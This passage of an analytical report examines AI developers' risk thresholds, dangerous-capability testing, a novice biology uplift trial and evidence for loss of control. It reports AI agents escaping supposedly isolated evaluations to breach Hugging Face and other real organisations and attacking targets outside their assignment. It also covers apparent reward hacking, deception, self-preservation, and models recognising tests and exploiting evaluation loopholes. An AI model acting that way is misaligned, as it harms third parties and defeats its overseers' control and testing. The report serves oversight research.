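The distinction affects which safeguards make sense. In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that the lower threat depends on many people reaching an unguarded model, which they would more probably do with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards) than by stealing the model. Filters on the public product are therefore the main defence against this threat. A well-resourced team might manage to steal a model, so for CB-2 Anthropic recommends that the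 industry guard its models to roughly the second-highest level on a security scale from RAND, a policy research institute. Its own, more modest plan for CB-2 is to apply protections at least as strong as its present ones to a wider set of uses, and to advise policymakers on how to detect such threats early.

The wording of CB-2 soon caused trouble. Anterola and colleagues report that in the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that if the text was taken "at face value", this model and "many models already" gave significant help with novel weapons. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.7 did not pass the threshold, because a literal reading did not match the danger it had in mind. On 26 May it revised the text "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its online version history (Anthropic, 2026).

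ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party summary, paraphrases the new test as whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. If that is accurate, the new threshold is much harder to reach than "significantly help". ConductAtlas adds that Anthropic regards the change as a clarification. To its credit, Anthropic admitted the problem publicly before fixing it, but a company that moved a threshold because its models had reached it would leave much the same record. The two explanations would be much easier to tell apart if Anthropic had published worked examples of what did and did not count as significant help before the test results came in.

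### What Anthropic changed about pausing

In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model if adequate safeguards were not ready, whatever its competitors were doing. In February 2026 it replaced this with promises that depend on what its competitors do.

Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations. First, if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies if competitors are close behind and careless.

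The definition of "highly capable" narrows the promise further. For now, Anthropic judges it only by whether the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. A model could therefore cross CB-2 without triggering either commitment to delay. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, as any company can.

Anthropic's reason is that catastrophic risk depends on all developers together. If the careful ones stop while the careless ones continue, it argues, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument, and a unilateral pause might well achieve little, but every developer can use it. Any company can say that its model adds little to the danger its competitors already pose, and if they all say so, the total danger rises while each company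 meets its own standard.

Anthropic has built in some protection against this. If the absolute risk from the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on such a comparison, it must publish the comparison. If the comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the decision needs approval from the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission.

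### What a framework leaves out

A developer can find that a model has crossed a risk threshold only if it has set a threshold for that risk. Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked persuasion, the ability of a model to change what people believe or do, as one of its categories of severe risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion and kept three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

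The change followed from new criteria. The Decoder reported that OpenAI now treats a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion probably fails the last criterion, since opinions usually shift slowly and can shift back. Fortune reports that some experts praised the revision's clearer categories and its attention to new threats such as models that copy themselves, while others were worried. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key areas of risk.

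In the same year, Shanghai AI Laboratory kept persuasion in its risk report and put most of the models it tested in a "yellow zone", which calls for stronger precautions. The two organisations need not have disagreed about any measurement, since OpenAI had just removed its scale for persuasion. The lack of a persuasion result in OpenAI's framework therefore does not mean that OpenAI found the risk to be low, though OpenAI may be right that watching for real influence campaigns works better than testing models before release.

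Anthropic's policy also has a gap. The 2025 version mentioned cyber attacks but put off setting a threshold, and the 2026 rewrite left the category out. Anterola and colleagues describe the result in April 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both had new models that could attack computer networks. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI classed its model as High and added safeguards under its framework. Anthropic's model was stronger, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for it to cross. A company can still restrict a model at its own discretion, but then outsiders have no rule to hold it to.

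Scope also includes whose losses count as severe. A 2026 taxonomy of severe AI risks centred on Africa defines harm partly by share of GDP and by local vulnerability. SB 53's threshold of $1 billion in damage is about 0.003% of a year's output in the United States, but 10% in a country whose economy produces $10 billion a year. Similarly, an outbreak of a given size will usually kill more people where there are fewer hospitals. A fixed threshold in dollars or deaths is easier to apply across borders, but it can exclude an event that would ruin a small economy.

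### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the main frontier developers promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. A capability threshold therefore expresses a risk tolerance, even when it gives no figure for risk. That figure depends on facts the threshold doesn't include.

In the invented example, suppose ten groups of novices each attempt one attack a year. If each has a 0.25% chance of success, one attack would succeed every 40 years on average. At the threshold, the chance is 0.5%, and one would succeed every 20 years. If a successful attack killed a million people, the developer would be accepting up to 25,000 additional expected deaths a year before its stronger safeguards applied, possibly without anyone at the company intending or calculating this. With 100 groups, the figure would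 be ten times as high.

In two older industries, aviation and nuclear power, public authorities set the limit on risk and state it openly. Ziosi and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that failures that would prevent a US airliner from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Regulators have decades of operating experience with aircraft and reactors, but no such record exists for AI-assisted biological attacks, so an AI developer that published a similar number today would mostly be guessing.

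That is a better excuse for the missing number than for leaving the decision to companies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it, then inform the board and the trust. Outside reviewers may criticise the assessment in public but cannot veto a release. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request such a review, and it approves the choice of reviewers. These are real checks, but nobody in the process represents the people who would die in an attack. A company's staff know the most about its models, which is a reason to have them estimate the risk but gives them no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear.

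Ziosi and colleagues deliberately offer questions instead of solutions. They ask how developers could tie their criteria to actual harm, and how anyone could compare companies that use different baselines. They also observe that developers often leave out a safety margin for abilities the tests missed or safeguards that users bypass. They raise the question of combined risk as well. Developers tend to judge each risk separately, so a model could be slightly below the thresholds for biology, cyber attacks and AI research and pass every time, even though the three risks together might be too high.

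### Proposals for common thresholds

Anterola and colleagues go further and propose minimum thresholds for the whole industry, with one shared way of measuring them. Companies could set stricter rules but not weaker ones. For misuse, the researchers start from expected harm, which they calculate as

expected harm = number of attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They calculate this with and without AI and take the difference. Another multiplier accounts for how the model is released, since a model that anyone can download and alter exposes people to more harm than one a company offers only to vetted customers. The formula includes the number of attempts and the size of the harm, which a ratio such as 1.8 leaves out.

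How well this works depends on the risk. For cyber attacks, they suggest that stronger safeguards should apply as soon as a model completes the 32-step attack once within a fixed compute limit. For automated AI research, they propose a threshold at which a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. They think this threshold fits all three companies' wording.

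For biology, they conclude that nobody can yet set a defensible minimum. Sophisticated modern attacks have been so rare that researchers have nothing to check their estimates against, and no existing test is at once hard enough for current models, widely accepted, and relevant to the whole path. To set a threshold, they write, specialists would need to estimate how much the model helps at each stage, and a computer would combine those estimates in many simulated scenarios. The threshold would apply when the chance of success rose by more than a preset ratio, such as two, at the 90th percentile of those scenarios, and when the help affected the practical stages that now hold attackers back. The developer in the invented assessment would then have to ask specialists about the laboratory stage instead of assuming the model gives no help there.

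Common thresholds would still depend on assumptions. In an illustrative calculation, Anterola and colleagues find that public access to the most advanced models adds about $68 billion a year in expected cyber damage. They acknowledge that most of the inputs are their own estimates, and they count no benefit to defenders, although defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. With different assumptions about defence, the figure falls to about $31 billion. A shared method would, however, apply the same published assumptions to every company, and anyone could challenge them. Enforcing it would require an oversight body with the power to audit developers, and none exists yet.

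### The case for narrow, published thresholds

Adding more risks to these frameworks, as critics often want, has drawbacks. Testers have limited time, and a threshold for something like "harm to public debate" would leave them unsure what to measure. A developer that promised to prevent every serious harm could also claim success whatever happened. OpenAI requires that a risk be measurable, which keeps its list short and allows someone to show, at least in principle, that a model has crossed a threshold. The biological thresholds are far from precise, but they are precise enough for people to dispute the difference between 1.97 and 2.

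Published thresholds have also changed what developers do. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo called the launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 the first real test of Anthropic's policy. In internal tests, the model had been more effective than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons. Anthropic could not establish that the model had crossed the threshold, but applied the stricter safeguards anyway. The company says that it built better filters for dangerous requests because it had to meet its own standard, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. The evidence for the policy's influence is Anthropic's own account, though the filters and frameworks do exist.

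A vague principle would probably have produced less. It would also have been harder to break, and breaches are informative. In 2024 Anthropic admitted finishing one round of tests three days after its own deadline. The delay was trivial, but it would not have counted as a breach of a promise to "develop AI responsibly", which sets no deadline.

The weakness of this defence is that the company bound by the rule can also rewrite it. In the same 2024 revision, Anthropic raised its limit for the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter safeguards, it narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could manage such a theft and that the biological threat depended on large numbers of users. The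 argument is reasonable, and outsiders can judge it because Anthropic published both the old rule and the new one, but they could not have stopped the change.

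## What do dangerous-capability tests show about real danger?

Developers apply their thresholds using dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model can do tasks that experts think matter for severe harm. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of difficult laboratory questions correctly. To conclude that this makes an attack more likely, the developer has to assume that the score reflects real skill at solving laboratory problems and that the questions cover the problems that now stop attackers. The developer also has to assume that a person could get the help out of the model and act on it, and that the model will behave in use as it did in the test.

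Dangerous-capability tests can overstate or understate the real danger. A model will look more dangerous than it is if it saw the questions during training, and safer if testers prompted it badly. Even with perfect advice, an attacker may have no laboratory and no way to buy materials without alerting the supplier. An attacker who consults several models may get more help than a test of any single model would reveal.

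### What a score measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists have long faced this problem because they can't observe a trait such as extraversion directly, so they infer it from questionnaires and then check the inference. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tries the same approach on AI. The usual statistical method looks for a few underlying abilities that would explain a large collection of test scores. With language models, it tends to find one dominant factor, which appears to be little more than model size. Larger models do better at nearly everything, including biology, so a rising biology score doesn't by itself show that a model has gained something an attacker specifically needs.

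"Dangerous" can also mean several things that are only loosely related. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological topics. They measured how much hazardous knowledge each model had, how well it resisted a persistent user, and how usable its answers were once it gave in. The correlations between these measures were only 0.33 to 0.56, where 1 would mean that two measures ranked the models identically. These figures are rough because the sample was so small, but a developer who reports only one measure could easily give the wrong impression of the other two.

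The same study shows how much a score can depend on the grader. Jin and colleagues used an AI model to grade the answers, and it gave scores 18 to 24 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than three human experts did. Its ranking mostly matched the experts', so the researchers use it to compare models, not to measure absolute risk. But a capability threshold is an absolute level. If a developer set one at 60 points, a model could cross it when graded by the AI and fall well below it when graded by the experts.

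General AI benchmarks have similar problems. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveys 373 studies of how researchers evaluate language models. It cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the best models score so close together that small differences are not very informative. It also cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most of those benchmarks have nothing to do with weapons, so the figures apply only loosely to dangerous-capability tests.

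What a test shows also depends on whether the testers left the safeguards on. A test without safeguards estimates what someone could do after stealing the model or getting round its filters, while a test with them estimates what an ordinary customer could do. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found that developers rarely reported both results, though they praised OpenAI for doing so with its o1 model. Both are needed because a capable model with strong safeguards may be acceptable to offer behind a company's filters but unwise to release for download.

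### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Even a perfect exam of a model doesn't test the people who use it. The best evidence on users comes from a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

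The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together simulate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one laboratories use to deliver genes, not a pathogen. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The AI models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

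The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, far higher than the actual rates. Specialists and experienced forecasters in a companion survey had expected 12% without AI and 27% with it. At the actual rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if the models had doubled the odds of success.

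The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They chose this analysis after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than the planned one. It estimates that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range, which runs from AI reducing the chance of success to more than doubling it. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. Both ranges include the twofold improvement that Anthropic chose as its signal of concern, so the trial can't settle whether the models of mid-2025 had reached it.

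There are other hints of a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Those 21 leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps come in sequence and a person who gets ahead early will tend to count as ahead at several later steps.

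Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

This result does not prove safety. Hong and colleagues warn that it may be unsuitable as a worst-case estimate, and the trial's low statistical power alone justifies that warning. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. Developers have since released much stronger models, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. The trial also provides no evidence about trained scientists.

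The study does not support alarm either. About 94% of participants failed to complete the core sequence, even though the organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. An attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials unnoticed, work with something dangerous, and then release it. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that might welcome a null result, but the researchers registered their main outcome in advance and the funders had no authority over the design.

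### Was it the hands or the advice?

Novices gained far more from AI on tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on eight sets of biology problems that required no laboratory, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four sets for which the researchers had experts' scores.

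Only 57 people took part, and ten of them did all the written and multiple-choice work. A ratio also tends to look impressive when the starting point is low. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that novices with AI scored 28% on one virology test and leading experts scored 22%, while the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%. The novices therefore got much less from the models than the models could provide.

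The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That fits the popular idea of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire only by doing the work. But the studies also differed in their participants and in how they measured success, so the gap between 1.4 and 4.16 does not measure tacit knowledge.

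A reanalysis of the laboratory trial makes that explanation look less complete. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on a task that participants planned at the computer and then carried out at the bench. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed the planning step. Only 12 of them finished the task, which made the bench work look like the main obstacle. According to the notebooks, however, only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. That puts the completion rate among people with a workable plan at 41%, roughly double the 21% implied by the original count.

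Bad advice apparently caused much of the trouble. Joe Torres, one of the researchers who ran the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they think future trials could find greater uplift. They may well be right, but the 41% comes from a selected group. People who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench, and those with bad plans might have failed even with good ones.

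Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that inexperience is a poor defence because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports their argument, since more than half of the internet-only group learned cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. But few people in either group could do all three core tasks in eight weeks, which counts against it.

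These worrying findings are less independent than they look. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, published the reanalysis (jointly with RAND) and the essay on tacit knowledge. It also built the virology test, and several of its staff worked on the computer study. This overlap is no reason to dismiss the findings, but a replication by another team would strengthen them more than another study from SecureBio.

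### How strong is the evidence for loss of control?

Nobody can run this kind of trial on loss of control, because the danger comes from the AI system itself, not from a person it helps. Researchers instead test for properties that would make a system hard to control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (October 2026) reviewed 19 such studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They define loss of control as the point when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, and focus on systems that would actively resist correction. They used published threat models to identify eight properties that such a system would need.

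Some studies bear on several properties, so there were 25 assessments. For each one, three of the researchers independently scored construct validity, content validity (whether the study covers the whole property) and external validity (whether the result would hold outside the experiment). They marked each as "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient", and settled disagreements by majority vote. If any mark was "insufficient", they rated the finding speculative. Otherwise, they rated the property highly plausible if at least two marks were "reasonable" and weakly plausible if most were "caution", or highly or weakly implausible if the study found against it. They then combined the assessments for each property and worked out how the result would change with a stricter or more generous scorer.

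| Property | Assessments for / against | Judgement | Strict scorer | Generous scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization (pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong in use) | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
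| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how success is scored) | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in) | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
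| Strategic deception (creating false beliefs to achieve something) | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

The labels grade the evidence and are not probabilities, so "weakly plausible" does not mean "unlikely". Goal misgeneralization gets a better label than autonomous replication, although it rests on one study that may not have measured the property. Replication has two studies with better marks for construct validity, but their results conflict, which makes the property "speculative" under the rules. A second study of goal misgeneralization could therefore lower its label if its result conflicted with the first.

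The main weakness is external validity, on which none of the 25 assessments earned "reasonable". The self-preservation experiments show why. One put 16 models into invented crises where a model could keep its goal only by acting harmfully. In another, apparent self-preservation became much rarer when the researchers removed explicit information about the threat to the model's values. A model in such a scene may be protecting itself or continuing a story in which an AI does so. Uuk and colleagues cite Summerfield and others, who compare such research to the ape-language research of the 1970s, in which researchers were too quick to see human abilities in animals.

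The review's lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so the review doesn't come from sceptics. The researchers chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking positive results, but still found no positive result stronger than "weakly plausible".

They add that strong evidence may be impossible to get for the worst properties, because no responsible team would let a model try to spread across the open internet. In their view, regulators should therefore expect less evidence for these properties than for simpler risks. They also say that weak results in today's models do not refute the theoretical arguments, which may apply only to more capable systems. Both points are fair, but together they make it hard to say which experimental results should reduce concern. The theory would be easier to test if its supporters said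 how capable a model must be before they expect the behaviour to appear.

Situational awareness affects all the other tests, because a model that can tell when it is being tested could behave well only during the test, or deliberately do badly at something dangerous. Uuk and colleagues are inclined to doubt that models have this ability, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before and exploit loopholes in evaluations. They warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

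The conflict is partly about dates, since the review stopped collecting studies in August 2025, and partly about definitions, since recognising a test requires much less than fully understanding one's own situation. The evidence that models deliberately underperform is still thin, and the review rates both of its studies on this as speculative. But even a suspicion of being tested might change how a model behaves, so a good result on a safety test needs some check on whether the model had recognised the test.

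### "Cannot rule out"

When tests leave doubt, a developer can treat the model as dangerous anyway, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for biology in 2025. OpenAI has since done the same for cyber attacks. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) treated that model as High in cyber as a precaution, a first for an OpenAI launch. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra and paused any internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in cyber. Two days later it began a limited release, with a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

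The "cannot rule out" standard reverses the burden of proof, much as Aanonsen described in cybersecurity. Anyone who says the model is safe has to prove it, and the restrictions apply if nobody can show that it is safe or that it is dangerous.

The reversal is reasonable when a missed danger would do far more harm than a false alarm. Suppose, with invented figures, that extra safeguards cost a developer and its customers $100 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage if the model has the dangerous ability. The safeguards are worthwhile if the chance that it does is above 1%. If tests leave that chance at 20%, the developer has good reason to add them, even though the model probably lacks the ability.

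But the phrase doesn't imply a probability of 20%. It would be just as true if the probability were one in a million, and the safeguards would then cost 10,000 times as much as the damage they could be expected to prevent. Precaution also has drawbacks beyond the money a company spends, since a model that refuses advanced cyber requests refuses them from defenders too. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma": acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting can leave people exposed.

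A developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" a danger would be informative if the developer said in advance which test result would rule it out. This is becoming difficult in biology, where Anthropic already speaks of a "zone of ambiguity", and every new model may get the same precautionary label regardless of what it can do. A company could also like the label because it suggests that its product is powerful. Cyber capabilities are easier to test, because testers can give the model a network to attack and see whether it gets in.

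### From simulated networks to real ones

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has produced the best experimental evidence that the danger is real. In one test, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in more than half of its attempts. In the institute's cyber results, which it discussed in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the models of 2026 were ahead of the trend since 2024.

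This is a strong measure of ability because breaking into a network is very close to the harm described in the threat model. Evaluators don't have to guess how a novice would use the model's advice, or whether the novice has the manual skill to carry it out. It is still uncertain how the model would do against a company whose staff notice an intruder and respond, and how far the developer's safeguards would stop a customer from using the model for such an attack.

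Later tests also measured what a model does without being asked. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that a pre-release version of Astra completed attacks on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were simulated, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off. Still, unlike a high score, this finding concerns the model's tendencies as well as its ability.

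In July 2026, a developer's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation that was supposed to be isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without authorisation, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

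Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it had set up wrongly, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). In September Anthropic disclosed another incident, according to Reuters, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites over the summer.

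These cases supply the evidence from outside the laboratory that the loss-of-control review found missing, because the break-ins happened at real organisations. The review's search for studies ended before it could include them. The cases also show that a developer can fail to notice what its own agents are doing until after the victim has reported it. That is close to the review's definition of loss of control, if only for a few days.

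The incidents are much weaker evidence about causes. Nobody controlled the conditions, and human error contributed, since the companies had set their models to attack things and then failed to contain them. METR thought the agents at Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. That resembles reward hacking and gives little support to the idea that the agents were trying to preserve themselves or gain power. The incidents also don't show how often such failures happen, because the public accounts don't include the number of similar evaluations that ended without trouble. The institute's 29.2% is a rate, but it applies to simulated targets.

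Estimating how much damage such attacks might do in a year requires further assumptions about attackers, victims and defences. The break-ins also provide little evidence about biological risk, because an agent on a network learns within seconds whether an attempt has worked and can try again thousands of times, whereas the novices in the laboratory trial had eight weeks and their cells took days to grow.

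## How are numerical risk scores calculated, and how reliable are they?

The break-ins of 2026 showed that AI agents can attack real networks, but governments and developers also need to know how large the risk is so that they can make plans and set thresholds. A risk score is a number or grade that represents the size of a risk or the severity of a weakness. Analysts estimate the damage from AI-assisted attacks in dollars per year, and security teams use formulas to rate weaknesses in software. Governments place national threats on grids of likelihood and impact, and outside reviewers grade developers' safety frameworks. All these scores mix facts with judgements, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell how much comes from each.

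### Expected damage per year

To estimate a year's damage from one kind of attack, analysts can multiply four factors:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Anterola and colleagues' proposal for common thresholds uses the same product but counts all attempts together. In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each attack two small companies a year. Five per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is 100 × 2 × 0.05 × $1 million, or $10 million a year.

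Because the four factors are multiplied, small changes to each one compound. If AI raises every factor by 20%, the total rises to about $21 million, because 1.2 to the fourth power is 2.07. If AI doubles every factor, the total is $160 million. Errors compound in the same way. If an analyst's estimate of each factor could be half or double the true value, the total could come out anywhere from $0.6 million to $160 million, a 256-fold range.

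Those extremes occur only if all four estimates are too high or all four are too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical combined error is a factor of four instead of 16. But independence is an optimistic assumption, because an expert who thinks AI is very useful to criminals will probably give high values for all four factors.

In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published one of the first systematic attempts to estimate these factors for AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing (fraudulent messages) by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, it first estimates the damage if attackers get no real help from AI, and then the damage with that help.

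To calculate an attack's chance of success, the researchers divided the attack into stages, such as getting into a network, moving between machines and stealing data, and multiplied the chances of success at each stage, as in the example of the novice with the pathogen. To account for AI, they used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software weaknesses. For each factor, they asked how its value would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task.

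The researchers could not answer that question from data, so they asked experts for estimates. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part in a modified Delphi study, with two rounds of estimates and a discussion in between. The nine considered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals steal and lock a victim's files and demand payment. That scenario alone required 50 best guesses from each expert, each with a range and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

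A computer then repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. Each draw used a single expert's answers for all the factors, which keeps the errors correlated, as they probably are in reality.

With the AI of late 2025, expected damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose the most for phishing by amateurs. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one.

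In the other two scenarios, espionage by top-level states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts' reasons were that current tools would get in the way of skilled attackers or mislead them. But Murray and colleagues also trace part of the fall to the way the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, the study fitted distributions whose average is

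average = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

In an invented example, the baseline damage from an attack is most likely $1 million but could be anywhere from $0.5 million to $10 million, with an average of $2.4 million. A simulated expert then estimates that the damage with AI is most likely $1.2 million, with a range of $0.8 million to $2 million, and the average falls to $1.3 million. The most likely figure has risen by 20%, but the risk appears to have nearly halved because the new range leaves out the worst cases.

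In the scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the choice between them greatly affected the estimated risk. The simulated experts' estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences compound when the quantities are multiplied. If three quantities are each 70% lower, their product is less than 3% of what it would have been. In the study, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

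Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The simulated experts sometimes assigned a lower risk to a model that could solve harder tasks, although the prompt specified that it could also solve all the easier ones. The humans were not always consistent either. One gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently overlooking it, and another gave the same estimate for every task regardless of difficulty. A few very high values also dominated the humans' total, pulling the average above the middle half of the simulated outcomes.

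Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but they think the results can help with comparisons, such as deciding which attacks deserve attention first. Even these comparisons need some caution, because most are between scenarios that only simulated experts assessed. If the simulated experts' estimates were too low by the same proportion in every scenario, the comparisons would still hold, but a check on one scenario can't establish that.

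The model assumes that attackers have full use of the AI, with no working safeguards, and that defenders don't respond, which inflates its totals. It also leaves out entirely new kinds of attack and counts only economic losses, which lowers them. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the estimates for phishing, where the increase was largest, are extrapolated from hacking tasks.

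### Severity formulas

A severity score rates how serious a single software weakness is. The most widely used system is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. It runs from 0 to 10, with scores of 4.0 to 6.9 rated Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 to 10.0 Critical. The term "high-severity" in announcements about weaknesses found by AI models often comes from this scale.

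To score a weakness under CVSS version 3.1, an assessor answers eight multiple-choice questions, and the official specification assigns fixed numbers to the answers. One question is whether an attack can spread its effects beyond the component with the weakness. If it can't, the formula is:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, up to a maximum of 10

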